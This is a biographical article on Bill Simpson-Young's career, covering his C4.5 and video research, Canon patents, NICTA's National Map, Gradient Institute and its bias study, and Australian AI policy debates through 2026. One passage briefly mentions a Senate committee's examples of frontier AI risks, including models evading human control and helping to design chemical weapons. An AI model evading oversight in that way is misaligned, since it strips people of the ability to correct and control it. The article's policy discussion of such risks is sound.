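# Bill Simpson-Young: career in Australian computing research and leadership of Gradient Institute

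## Software engineering, Canon and NICTA: the career up to 2015

Bill Simpson-Young is an Australian technologist and the chief executive of Gradient Institute, a Sydney nonprofit that researches and advises on the safe and responsible use of artificial intelligence. He co-founded the institute in 2018, after more than 25 years in computing research and development.

Simpson-Young has degrees in computer science, history of art and cognitive science, according to his Gradient Institute staff biography. His first job was as a software engineer and research assistant in machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from examples, and he worked on C4.5, a program by the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan. The job was probably at the University of Sydney, since Quinlan was based there in the mid-1990s and a later biography from the media and events company FST lists research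 there among Simpson-Young's past work. The dates of the job are not on record.

### C4.5

C4.5 builds a decision tree from a table of past cases with known outcomes. The tree is a series of questions that leads each new case to a predicted class. Quinlan (1996) set out the method in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*. The program picks a question about one attribute (is this applicant's income above $40,000?), divides the cases by their answers, and repeats the procedure inside each group until the group contains only one class or meets some other stopping rule. It compares possible questions by measuring uncertainty in bits. If p_j is the share of cases in class j, the uncertainty of a set is −Σ p_j log₂ p_j, and the gain from a question is the uncertainty before the split minus the weighted average uncertainty of the groups after it.

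Gain alone favours questions with many answers. Suppose a lender has records of ten borrowers, five who repaid and five who defaulted, so there is one bit of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question that separates the two groups perfectly gains the full bit. So does "what is the customer's number?", which puts each borrower on a separate branch but is useless for predicting whether an eleventh will repay. C4.5 therefore divides the gain by the information in the split itself, which is one bit for the yes-or-no question and about 3.3 bits for the customer number. The first question scores 1 and the second 0.3.

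A tree grown this way often fits accidents in the data, so C4.5 then cuts it back from the leaves towards the root. *Top 10 algorithms in data mining* (Wu, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) explained that the program sets each leaf's estimated error rate on new cases higher than its error rate on the old ones. Under the default setting, a leaf that covers six cases without a mistake gets an estimated error rate of about 21%. C4.5 replaces a branch with a single leaf wherever the leaf's estimated error would be no higher than the branch's. Quinlan's book *C4.5* (1993) included the whole program, about 8,800 lines of C.

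Businesses wanted such trees because they could be accurate and people could read them. *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (Langley and Simon, 1995) describes their use at American Express UK, where loan officers decided borderline credit applications by hand and predicted defaults correctly no more than half the time. Donald Michie and colleagues used 1,014 past cases to produce a tree of about 20 nodes that was right for 70% of the borderline applicants. The company adopted it, partly because staff could explain its decisions to applicants.

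Gradient Institute calls C4.5 one of the world's first machine-learning technologies in commercial use. That is a fair description of the family of programs, but a little imprecise for C4.5 itself. Michie published the American Express work in 1989, four years before Quinlan's book. Khabaza (1999), in *The Story of Clementine*, recalled that the software firm Integral Solutions was already offering a version of ID3, the forerunner of C4.5, when it started up in 1989. Most commercial data-mining toolkits later included C4.5 or a variant, according to Togaware's *Data Mining*, and a commercial successor, See5/C5.0, replaced it in 1997. Researchers who voted on the leading data-mining algorithms in 2006 put C4.5 in their top ten. Quinlan designed C4.5, and Simpson-Young worked on the software as an engineer and assistant.

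### Video research, Unisys and Canon

By 1997 Simpson-Young was working on video. *FRANK* (Simpson-Young and Yap, 1997) describes a trial in which film and television researchers searched footage in distant archives over an experimental high-speed network between cities. FRANK, the "film/TV researchers archival navigation kit", linked video playback to transcripts and shotlists, which could be stored on different machines across the network. Researchers could find a passage by searching text instead of winding through tape. Simpson-Young, Yap and colleagues presented the interface at a human-computer interaction conference in Sydney that July (*The FRANK Video Navigation Interface*, 1997).

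He then led research and development for two technology companies, Unisys and Canon. Almost nothing about his work at Unisys is public. At Canon he joined the executive team of Canon Information Systems Research Australia (CiSRA), the company's research and development arm in Sydney. Patent Leaderboard's *William Simpson-Young* lists him among the inventors of two US patents issued to Canon in 2004.

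The first, US 6,748,421, *Method and system for conveying video messages*, dates from June 2004. Like FRANK, it addresses the problem that video is slow to search, in this case video sent by email. Its inventors also include Yap and Nadine Ozkan from the FRANK work. The inventors gave the example of a manager who records a weekly report with tasks for several people scattered through it. Each recipient might watch the report once, then need to find one task again days later, and rewinding is a poor way to do that.

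The inventors' solution was to attach an outline to the recording, with a hierarchy of labelled entries that each point to a moment in the video or to a start and end time. A sender can delete or move a section of the video by deleting or moving its entry, and can record new footage to fit an existing outline. In the simplest version, the recipient gets an ordinary video and only the sender benefits from the outline. In a fuller version, the outline is sent with the message so the recipient can go straight to the right part. The inventors built a working system in Java.

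US patent 6,824,045, *Method and system for using multiple smartcards in a reader*, followed in November 2004, with Yap and Simpson-Young as its only inventors. It addresses a practical problem with smartcards. Inserting a card often opens a session with a program, and removing it closes the session. If the program then needs data from a second card, the usual solution is a second reader, like the slot for a salesperson's card on the back of a shop's payment terminal.

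Yap and Simpson-Young supported the use of several cards in one slot by giving the controlling software two modes. In the normal mode, removing the card ends the session. When a program needs another card, it sends a message that switches the software to the second mode, which keeps the session open while the user swaps cards. The software then reads the new card and passes its data to the waiting program. Another version sorts cards into groups. A "base" card holds a group number and descriptions of its "member" cards, and the system enables a member card's functions only if the group numbers match.

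These are modest, specific inventions about how people handle everyday devices. FST credited his teams with technology "used in millions of devices" but named no product. The patents cannot confirm or refute this, because a patent is not evidence of sales.

### NICTA and the National Map

Simpson-Young's next documented employer was National ICT Australia (NICTA), a national research centre for information and communications technology. The federal government chose its founders through a competition in 2002, to address a weakness in long-term computing research. Most of the money came from the federal communications department and the Australian Research Council, and state governments, universities and industry also contributed. At its peak in 2012, NICTA had more than 700 people in four cities, about half of them graduate students.

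NICTA's fact sheet *National Map* describes research groups in fields such as machine learning, computer vision and optimisation, and business teams that looked for applications in areas such as security, transport and the environment. An Engineering and Technology Development team supported their projects and helped turn research results into products. Simpson-Young directed that team and was a member of NICTA's executive.

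The best-documented product of his teams is the National Map, a website that shows government data on a map of Australia. NICTA built it for the Department of Communications, working closely with Geoscience Australia, the federal agency for geology and mapping. The National Map fact sheet lists Simpson-Young as the technical contact and Peter Leihn, who directed the environment business team, as the business contact. Malcolm Turnbull, then communications minister, announced the beta version on 9 July 2014.

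For example, the Department of Communications kept the data for the site's broadband availability and quality layer on its own server, which answered requests using standards from the Open Geospatial Consortium, an international body for location data. Under one common standard, Web Map Service (WMS), a program sends the name of a layer and the corners of an area, and the server sends back a picture of that layer for that area.

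The National Map's catalogue listed the layer for users and recorded where the software should request it. The catalogue also drew lists of datasets from public collections such as data.gov.au, the federal government's open-data site. If an agency placed a dataset there in a supported format, the map included it automatically, and the agency did not need to contact NICTA.

When a user selected the broadband layer, NICTA's TerriaJS software ran in the user's browser and requested the layer from the department's server. Browsers block some requests to other websites, and some servers require a login. In those cases, a server component of TerriaJS made the request instead. TerriaJS then displayed the result through one of two open-source programs, Cesium for a three-dimensional globe or Leaflet for a flat map. The user could add layers from other agencies or follow a link to download the data.

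Cesium (2014) wrote that the National Map stored no data of its own, while NICTA wrote that it "typically" did not. Either way, the agency that collected the data remained responsible for it, and a correction on its server could reach the map without anyone updating a second copy. The design also addressed the cost of publishing location data. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, later explained that organisations had been putting this data on custom maps in specialised websites, which were expensive to develop and made the data hard to reuse.

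Open standards and open code kept the government from depending on one supplier. Any mapping program that supported the standards could read data from the same servers, and NICTA released the core software under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others copy, change and sell it. NICTA also contributed improvements to Cesium, including to its terrain and map tiles.

With direct access, a layer can be only as fast and reliable as the server behind it. A review from the day after the launch, eGovAU's *Minister Turnbull launches brilliant #opendata National Map of Australia* (2014), was enthusiastic, but the reviewer found that the map loaded slowly, especially as more layers were added, and could not get the "Add data" function to work. The reviewer attributed the slowness to modest hosting for a beta version.

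Other developers soon used both the data and the code. By September 2015 the map offered more than 3,000 public datasets, according to the Department of Communications' *NationalMap showcased at GovHack 2015* (2015). Teams at GovHack, an annual contest for building things with government data, had used it for an app that shows which areas are prone to disasters and another that matches homeless young people with older Australians who have room to share. Propeller Aeronautics extended the software so that businesses could work with drone data, and the same technology supported a map for the renewable energy industry. Later users took the software well beyond its original purpose. A talk hosted by OSGeo, a foundation for open-source mapping software, listed Digital Earth Africa and the Victorian government's "digital twin", a virtual model of the state, among these users.

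Simpson-Young also co-founded Terria, a venture that developed around this software inside NICTA. Terria, which NICTA called "a NICTA company", built mapping and data-analysis services for paying customers on top of the free code. His documented role was in engineering, as director of the development team and technical contact for its main project. TerriaJS's *Contributors* lists him first among 27 people from NICTA and its successor, followed by outside contributors from bodies such as Geoscience Australia and the United States Geological Survey, but the order does not show who wrote what.

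Terria became an independent company much later, when Simpson-Young had already been running Gradient Institute for years. CSIRO's *Terria bites into billion dollar geospatial tech market* (2024) announced that Terria had left the agency with investment from the fund Main Sequence, with Ana Belgun as chief executive and Amber Standley as chief experience officer. Belgun said that Terria began in 2014 and had since been used by millions of people and with more than 15,000 datasets.

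### Teaching at the University of Sydney

During his later years at NICTA, Simpson-Young also designed and taught a Masters course at the University of Sydney, "Understanding IT Innovations", for computing professionals who wanted to recognise important shifts in technology and create commercially successful products. It covered how new technologies spread, why some displace established businesses, how intellectual property works and what organisational culture helps people innovate. It also covered open-source strategy, which his own team was practising with TerriaJS. According to the University of Sydney's *Bill Simpson-Young*, he taught the course for seven years. He stopped in 2016, the year after NICTA merged with CSIRO's digital research unit to form Data61.

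## Data61 and the founding of Gradient Institute, 2015 to 2022

The merger that created Data61 followed budget cuts. The federal government cut $115 million over four years from CSIRO in its 2014 budget and decided to stop funding NICTA after June 2016, according to iTnews' *NICTA no more as CSIRO takes over*. NICTA was reluctant to merge. Its chief executive, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, led a search for other funding until he resigned in late 2014, according to Information Age's *CSIRO NICTA merger goes ahead*. In a joint statement that CSIRO (2015) published on 28 August 2015, two federal ministers announced that researchers from both organisations would form Data61. CSIRO and NICTA each contributed about 350 staff. Adrian Turner, an entrepreneur who had spent 18 years in Silicon Valley, led Data61.

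Sources disagree about when Data61 began. CSIRO's *Computational Informatics and Digital Productivity* (2016) dates the merger to August 2015, but a government web page, *Data61*, gives 2016 as the year it was officially formed. The dates probably differ because the merger took most of a year. In Data61's *FY2016/17 Year in Review* (2017), Turner described the year to June 2017 as its first official year of operations. That year began just as NICTA's federal funding ran out.

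### Director of Engineering and Design

At Data61, Simpson-Young was Director of Engineering and Design and a member of the executive team. He led about 100 data scientists, engineers, user experience designers and product managers. According to FST Media, their job was to build products and online platforms from Data61's research, much the same work he had done at NICTA. Jon Whittle, a later director of Data61, told CSIRO that the Engineering and Design program was unique because it could put new ideas into use quickly, and that universities had nothing like it.

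A biography from these years on a website of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists his group's fields as data privacy, spatial technologies, logic systems and machine learning. Data61's review of 2016/17 describes projects in several of these fields but does not credit individual teams. In computational law, the Regulation as a Platform project translated government rules into logic that other organisations' software could use. For example, if a rule required any café with more than 20 seats to have a second exit, a program could use the translated rule to check a floor plan. In data privacy, the N1 system let analysts learn from encrypted data without seeing all of it. Data61 also kept releasing new versions of the National Map every month.

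Simpson-Young's later biographies also list "ethically-aware" machine learning, which means building fairness and other ethical aims into the design of systems that learn from data. This became the main subject of his next organisation.

Simpson-Young left the directorship in 2018. ZDNet's *Data61 leads new 'ethical' artificial intelligence institute* describes Hilary Cinis as acting director of Engineering and Design at the time of Data61's annual conference that year, so he had probably handed over the daily work before his new job was publicly announced.

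### The founding of Gradient Institute

Gradient Institute was announced on 13 December 2018 as an independent nonprofit created by Data61, the insurer IAG and the University of Sydney, with Simpson-Young as chief executive. CSIRO (2018) gave the institute's goal as a "world where all systems behave ethically". It would do research, train people, advocate policies and publish open-source tools that businesses and governments could adapt.

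All three founding partners helped fund the institute, according to MINT Lab's *Gradient Institute*. The lead partner was IAG, Australia's largest general insurer, which has given the institute substantial grants ever since, according to Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report*. The chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, came from IAG's subsidiary Ambiata. The chief executive and at least one researcher, Dan Steinberg, came from Data61. Steinberg worked at NICTA and then Data61 before joining the institute in 2019, according to CSIRO's *Dan Steinberg*. The university offered a wider range of disciplines. Deputy vice-chancellor Duncan Ivison said that research universities could draw on the humanities and social sciences as well as science and engineering, according to University of Sydney's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence* (2018). The institute's office is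 on the university's campus. Gradient Institute now lists only IAG and the university as foundation members.

IAG had a commercial interest in the subject. It was using AI to calculate customers' premiums, and its chief customer officer, Julie Batch, hoped IAG would be an early user of the institute's tools, according to iTnews' *IAG teams up with Data61, USyd over AI ethics institute*. Batch stressed that the institute was independent. It is a separate company, but its research might lead it to criticise the pricing of IAG, one of its main backers.

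Simpson-Young ran the organisation and Caetano directed the research. Caetano had spent ten years in NICTA's machine learning group, as a researcher and later a manager, according to Gradient Institute's *Tiberio Caetano*. In 2013 he co-founded Ambiata, where he led the design of algorithms that made decisions about millions of consumers, including what price to offer them and how to score their credit. This gave him practical experience with the kind of system the institute set out to improve. IAG bought Ambiata in 2014.

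The institute gives 2019 as the year it was formed, because the partners announced it before it legally existed. *What does GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD do for the Australian Government?*, a profile based on public registers, dates the institute's incorporation to 20 February 2019.

Gradient Institute was a much smaller operation than the one Simpson-Young had left. In the 2020 financial year it had eight full-time-equivalent staff and revenue of $2.5 million, according to CivicGraph's *GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD*, and it stayed near that size through 2022. Federal contracts brought in only about $34,000 from 2020 to 2022. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, became a client in 2021.

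The institute also contributed to the federal government's AI Ethics Framework, published in November 2019. Gradient Institute's *Turbocharging ethical AI in Australia* (2020) announced an alliance with Ethical AI Advisory, a consultancy led by Catriona Wallace. The institute would check AI systems against ethical goals and train the professionals responsible for those systems, while Wallace's firm would train boards and executives.

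### The founding argument

At the launch, Simpson-Young said that AI learns from data and that data reflects the past, but "we want the future to be better than the past". A program that learns from people's unfair decisions will repeat them unless its designers choose otherwise, because nothing in the records marks those decisions as mistakes.

His example was recruitment, where systems that use historical data can be biased against groups that have been rare in an occupation. Suppose 80 men and 20 women, all qualified, applied for engineering jobs at a company, and its managers hired 60 of the men (75%) and 10 of the women (50%). A program that learns from these records to predict who will be hired could give a qualified man a score of 0.75 and an equally qualified woman 0.5.

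The next year 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women apply, and the company has 50 interviews to offer. If the highest scorers get them, all 50 go to men. Under the managers' old pattern, about 30 would have gone to men and 20 to women. The program has made the old bias worse, because ranking people by score turns a moderate difference into total exclusion.

In its report on the launch, iTnews noted a similar recent case at Amazon, where a recruitment algorithm had learned from the prevalence of men in the technology industry to rank women's résumés lower.

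The designers in the invented case could train the program to predict how well people do the job instead of whether managers hired them, or they could rank men and women separately. They could also delete each applicant's sex from the records, but this may achieve little if other details, such as membership of a women's sports club, reveal it.

Simpson-Young's argument shows that designers have a choice, but not which choice is fair or who should make it. If 70 men and 30 women qualified the following year, again for 50 interviews, equal numbers would mean 25 interviews for each sex, giving a woman an 83% chance and a man 36%. Equal chances would mean 35 interviews for men and 15 for women. People can reasonably defend either result, and engineering cannot determine which is fair. The launch statements did not specify whether the decision belonged to engineers, employers, regulators or applicants.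 Ivison came closest when he called for researchers to critique one another and engage the community.

### The algorithmic bias study

The institute faced a more technical version of the same problem in its work with the Australian Human Rights Commission. *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020) simulates an electricity retailer that uses AI to choose which applicants to offer a competitively priced contract.

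The paper's seven authors were Finn Lattimore, Simon O'Callaghan, Zoe Paleologos, Alistair Reid, Holli Sargeant, Andrew Thomsen and Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner. The institute ran the simulations and wrote the technical content, according to Gradient Institute's *Australian Human Rights Commission*. Data61, the consumer group CHOICE and the Consumer Policy Research Centre were also partners. The authors thanked Simpson-Young in the acknowledgements, and he spoke for the institute when the Commission released the paper in November 2020.

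The researchers used invented customers to protect real people's privacy and to introduce one source of bias at a time, which is impossible with real data that may contain several. The results therefore show how bias can arise and how well different remedies work under known conditions, but not how common bias is. The researchers stressed that they were not describing the conduct of real electricity companies.

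The simulated retailer used logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. It estimates the probability p that an applicant will be profitable as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income, and each w is the weight the program learned for that fact from data on past customers. The constant b sets the starting point. The retailer offers a contract to anyone whose p is above a chosen threshold.

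Lattimore and colleagues compared the results for different groups on three measures:

- Selection parity: the retailer accepts the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: it accepts the same share of the profitable customers in each group.
- Precision parity: the same share of the accepted customers in each group turns out to be profitable.

These measures can conflict even when the predictions are perfect. In another invented example, two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 would be profitable in the first group and 40 in the second. A perfect program accepts only the profitable applicants, which satisfies equal opportunity and precision parity but fails selection parity. To accept 60 from each group, the retailer must also take 20 unprofitable applicants from the second, which lowers precision there to 67%, compared with 100% in the first.

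In the study's first scenario, the simulated data correctly reflected the lower average incomes of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, and the model was accurate, yet it offered them fewer contracts. Lowering the threshold for the disadvantaged group evened out the selection rates, but the retailer then accepted more unprofitable customers. According to the study, the retailer would probably have to cancel those customers' debts and bear the cost.

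In the second scenario, the model was trained on outdated data from a time when women appeared less profitable than men. It accepted 13% fewer of the profitable women than of the profitable men. When the researchers removed sex from the data, the gap narrowed, but the model gave a large negative weight to browsing history associated with women. Training on current data almost eliminated the gap, though a real company may not have enough recent records to do this.

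The third scenario is the most troubling, because the problem barely showed up in two of the three measures. The researchers imagined call-centre staff who were less willing to give customers of south-east Asian background extra time to pay. Those customers then built up more late payments and looked less profitable in the company's records. The model learned to reject similar people, but the groups differed by only 1% on equal opportunity and precision parity. Both measures rely on the company's records of who was profitable, and those records were biased. Selection parity showed a gap, but real differences in profitability could also have caused one.

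In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *New tools for fairer AI* (2020), Simpson-Young said that "algorithmic biases in AI systems can be identified" and that developers could then address them. This is true of most of the scenarios, but in the third, statistical tests on the data alone may miss the bias, so a company may also need to investigate how its staff produced the data.

The last two scenarios concerned young people. A missing credit history may be a warning sign in a 50-year-old but means little in a 20-year-old, and a model needs enough information to tell the two cases apart. In the fourth scenario, people under 25 made up less than 1% of 10,000 training records. The model was 94% accurate on the training data but only 87% accurate on young applicants. It accepted young people 23% more often than older people overall but accepted suitable young people 9% less often, so it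 was choosing the wrong young people. Adding 900 records of young customers raised its accuracy for young applicants to 90%.

For the fifth scenario, the researchers supplied plenty of records of young people but removed age and any proxies for it. The model now favoured the over-25s, although similar shares of both groups were suitable. Restoring age raised overall accuracy from 88% to 90% and narrowed the gaps between the groups. By contrast, removing sex had reduced bias in the second scenario. They concluded that deleting a protected attribute is rarely an effective way to make a system fairer, and advised companies to test the effect before deploying a system.

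Australian law settles some of the questions that the measures leave open. It prohibits discrimination by race, sex and age in the supply of goods and services, and the paper found a risk of unlawful discrimination in all five scenarios. The law also permits some special measures to help disadvantaged groups, so taking sex or age into account is not always unlawful. The paper defined algorithmic bias more broadly than unlawful discrimination, as "erroneous or unjustified differential treatment" between groups. Engineers can measure error if they have reliable data, but whether a difference is justified is a matter of judgement. Beyond what the law requires, the paper largely left that judgement to the companies using the systems.

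## Government advisory roles and public positions on AI risk, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the New South Wales government appointed Simpson-Young to a committee of 11 experts to advise on AI in its own systems. The committee was the first of its kind for any Australian government, according to iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*. Ian Oppermann, the state's chief data scientist, chaired it. The members included Edward Santow, a co-author of the algorithmic bias study, and Lee Hickin, Microsoft Australia's national technology officer.

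The committee's first job was to help develop an AI assurance framework, a procedure for judging a system's risk from the data it uses and the decisions it produces. The committee later became the NSW AI Review Committee, which examines individual high-risk systems.

Suppose a state housing agency wants software that ranks applicants for public housing. The agency first assesses the system using the state's AI Assessment Framework. If it finds a high or critical risk, it must refer the system to the committee through a government team called NSW GovAI. The committee might advise the agency to test the rankings for bias, or to leave the final decision to a person. The agency then chooses whether to follow the advice. According to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*, agencies keep "full decision-making authority and accountability".

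The weak point is the first step, in which the agency that wants the system also rates its risk. A rating that is too low keeps the system away from the committee. In September 2025 the framework required self-assessments only for custom-built AI projects worth more than $5 million, according to InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office*. Agencies then had to refer projects with high "residual risk", the risk that remains after safeguards. A cheap system can do as much harm as an expensive one, and Digital NSW now states the referral rule in terms of risk alone.

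That same month the NSW Government reorganised the committee. Santow became its first independent chair, and seven new members joined, including a police assistant commissioner and an insurer's chief privacy officer. Simpson-Young kept his seat. Digital NSW's current list of 12 members includes four of the original 11: Simpson-Young, Santow, the data scientist Fang Chen and the data ethicist Theresa Anderson.

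The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an unrelated federal body with almost the same name, the AI Review Committee, in June 2026. Its six members all work for the federal government, and Simpson-Young is not one of them.

### The pause letter and the Tech Mirror interview

When Simpson-Young launched the institute, he spoke mainly about systems that repeat unfair decisions from the past. In 2023 he also began to warn about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which raise concerns about public safety. A Senate committee later gave examples of what they might do, including helping to design chemical weapons, finding flaws in critical software and evading human control.

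In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. Simpson-Young and Tiberio Caetano, Gradient Institute's chief scientist, signed the letter.

In October 2023, the two men explained their decision in *Beyond the Pause*, a two-part Tech Mirror podcast interview with Johanna Weaver of the Tech Policy Design Centre. Caetano said that few people at the time recognised the potential problems with large language models, and that signing was "about sounding the alarm". Simpson-Young gave a more qualified defence, saying that the letter "was misreported quite a bit" and had succeeded in drawing attention to the risks, "whether or not it was ever pragmatic to pause", according to Gradient Institute's *Tech Policy Design Centre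 hopeful on AUS AI*. He was defending the letter as a warning, which is easier than defending its demand for a six-month pause. His remarks leave open whether he thought a pause would have made anyone safer.

Critics of the letter said that its concerns were too distant and that addressing harm from existing systems should come first. Simpson-Young replied, "We shouldn't let the current harms mean that we don't focus on tomorrow's harms." He pointed out that the institute was working on both by helping organisations apply Australia's AI ethics principles and contributing ideas before the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two concerns are compatible in principle, but a small nonprofit has to divide its staff time between them, and in his reply he did not say how.

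Simpson-Young said, "I want AI to be used," and called foundation models, the large models on which developers build many applications, "incredibly useful and world changing".

His main proposal in the interview was a permanent global committee to continue the work of the UK summit, which was due to open at Bletchley Park on 1 November, and to design what came next. "The sooner it's done, the easier it will be," he said. He thought Australia could lead. Weaver, a former cyber negotiator at the United Nations, said that might be realistic because the United States and China each wanted to constrain the other, and Australia had scientific expertise without a large commercial stake. According to the release about the episode, she also argued for liability, since developers who must pay for the harm they cause have a reason to build safer systems. They also discussed the benefits and dangers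 of open-source models.

Governments did part of what Simpson-Young had asked. Australia was one of 28 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, which supported an international network for research on frontier AI safety. An international panel then began to oversee a report on the state of the science, with Bronwyn Fox, CSIRO's chief scientist, representing Australia. The panel was a continuing group, as Simpson-Young had wanted, but its job was to assess evidence, and he had wanted it to plan a response as well.

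### The 2023 submission

The institute had already given the federal government its own, more detailed position in response to the discussion paper *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The industry department was considering a "risk-based" approach, in which developers and users of AI would have heavier duties where the risk was greater. Gradient Institute criticised this approach on two grounds.

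The first was that the approach did not match controls to the particular risks of each use. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays and could miss a tumour might count as high risk, and so might a program that shortlists job applicants and could reject people because of their race. A law that simply required human oversight of both might not help much with either problem, since a tired radiologist may trust the software and a recruiter may share its bias. The institute recommended that the government deal with such risks through existing laws and regulators, by making sure that regulators were applying those laws, explaining how the laws covered AI, and updating them where AI created new problems.

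The second criticism was that the paper did not acknowledge the new risks to public safety from frontier models. Existing regulators are poorly placed to handle these risks because a general-purpose model can be used in medicine, recruitment and almost any other field, so no single regulator is responsible for it. The institute wanted Australia to invest in standards for frontier models and ways to check compliance, promote international agreements to apply them, and then implement them at home.

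It also recommended a new government body with technical expertise. The body would help existing regulators, advise the government as the technology changed, and write and "potentially enforce" rules for developing frontier models.

The government's interim response of January 2024 accepted the criticism that current rules did not deal adequately with frontier models, but not the criticism of its risk-based approach. According to Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, it kept that approach partly because it had found that existing laws did too little to prevent harm before it happened. This is a serious objection to relying on existing law, although the institute had allowed for changes to it. The department received 510 submissions, so the effect of any one of them is hard to judge.

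### The AI Expert Group

The industry minister, Ed Husic, appointed Simpson-Young to a temporary AI Expert Group the following month. Its 12 members first met on 2 February 2024. They were to advise the department on testing, transparency and accountability for AI in high-risk settings, including options for mandatory guardrails (legal duties on people who develop or use such systems). They also had to consider how to define "high risk" and which kinds of law could impose the duties.

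*New artificial intelligence expert group* (Husic, 2024) lists eight of the 12 members as professors. The professors included Fox, Santow, the AI researchers Toby Walsh and Simon Lucey, and the legal scholars Jeannie Paterson and Kimberlee Weatherall. Terri Janke had expertise in Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, and the barrister Angus Lang had expertise in intellectual property and AI. Aurélie Jacquet, who chaired the national AI standards committee, had served with Simpson-Young and Santow on the first New South Wales committee.

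Husic said the group had the right mix of skills. The opposition called it a "missed opportunity", according to Cyber Daily's *Australian government stands up new expert AI group* (2024).

Before Simpson-Young's appointment, the institute had told the government that its risk-based approach would not manage risks well. He then helped to design a version of that approach. His own advice to the group is not public.

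In May 2024, while the group was still working, he also appeared before the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence for 45 minutes, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024). The institute also made a written submission to the inquiry.

Sources conflict on when the Expert Group ended. Husic's announcement and a notice from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) both gave 30 June 2024. But Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, wrote that its term finished in September, citing the terms of reference on the department's website that November. The department therefore probably extended the group's term. The later date also fits with the government publishing its proposals for guardrails in September.

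Digital NSW still describes Simpson-Young and Santow as current members of the group, but those profiles are almost certainly out of date. The group had finished its work by December 2025, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

### What happened to mandatory guardrails

The government's September 2024 proposals paper set out ten guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and users would have to test their systems before and after release, tell people how they made and used them, and take responsibility for managing the risks. According to a government release on Scimex, the Expert Group's work informed the paper.

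The paper offered three ways to make the guardrails law. Under the first, the government would add them to existing rules in each field, so the X-ray program would meet them under health regulation and the recruitment program under employment law. Under the second, a new framework law would define the guardrails once, and Parliament would amend other laws to match. The third was a single AI Act for the whole economy. The first was closest to what the institute had recommended in 2023 for everyday uses of AI.

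In November 2024 the Senate committee that had heard from Simpson-Young backed the third option, calling for "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses of AI, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. Pocock, an independent senator, wanted the government to introduce a bill in the next sitting period.

Instead, the government changed direction. Husic left the ministry in May 2025, and Tim Ayres replaced him. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the work on guardrails and introducing new AI laws only as a "last resort". It estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade.

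Gradient Institute disagreed with the Commission. Its reply accepted that conventional regulation can work well for traditional technologies and some forms of AI, but argued that advanced AI is different because its capabilities develop unpredictably, it has many uses, and scientists don't understand well how it works. Each of these is a problem for a government that waits for a gap in the law to appear before filling it. For example, unpredictable progress could leave little time to respond, and poor understanding makes it hard to know whether a fix has worked.

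The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and did not include the guardrails. Ayres denied that this approach was light-touch, saying that existing laws already applied to harm from AI and that regulators would enforce them. In its reply to the Senate committee in April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The institute had been arguing against such comparisons.

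In 2023, the institute advised using existing law for particular applications and introducing binding rules for frontier models. The plan as written resembles the first part of that advice, but Australia has not adopted the binding rules.

The government also dropped its plan for a permanent successor to the Expert Group. The group's terms of reference, quoted in Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), had promised a standing body to give regulators and policymakers continuing access to outside expertise. The 2024 budget included money for it. By February 2025 officials had cut 275 applicants to a shortlist of 12, who then heard nothing for six months, according to Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it*. The selection process cost $188,337. In *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI*, the opposition's industry spokesman,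 Hawke (2025), called the decision "a kick in the teeth" for business. The decision also left outside experts such as Simpson-Young without a standing federal panel to serve on.

### The Australian AI Safety Institute

Ayres's department said it would rely on consultations and a new body, the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government had announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the National AI Plan. According to Ayres (2025), its functions include technical assessments of AI, published research and work with similar institutes overseas.

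Gradient Institute had been calling for a similar body since July 2023, before the UK launched its own AI Safety Institute that November. It lists as part of that effort four submissions to the Treasury, the industry department and the Productivity Commission, a paper written with the charity Good Ancestors Policy, and a joint presentation to officials in Canberra. It described the new body's scope as "closely aligned" with its own proposals and acknowledged that many other organisations had contributed.

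The others included business groups, politicians and academics. Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors, told the Senate committee in August 2024 that Australia needed a body modelled on the UK's, because the existing National AI Centre had to promote the use of AI as well as its safety. Sadler was also the spokesperson for the campaign group Australians for AI Safety, according to Medianet (2024). Pocock then recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in its next budget. The Business Council of Australia also supported an institute, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*. ATSE, the national academy for technology and engineering, had recommended one a week before the announcement, according to its *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025).

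*As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), published in The Strategist, argued that Australia was the only signatory to the 2024 Seoul Declaration that had not met its commitments, which included creating an AI safety institute. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), where Santow is co-director, saw the announcement as confirming Australia's 2024 commitment to join an international network of such institutes.

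Gradient Institute's share of the credit is impossible to measure because so many others were calling for similar action. Its claim to have been early and persistent is reasonable, but its claim about scope is only partly right. The new body advises the government and has the technical expertise requested in the 2023 submission, but it is not a regulator, so it cannot enforce rules for frontier models.

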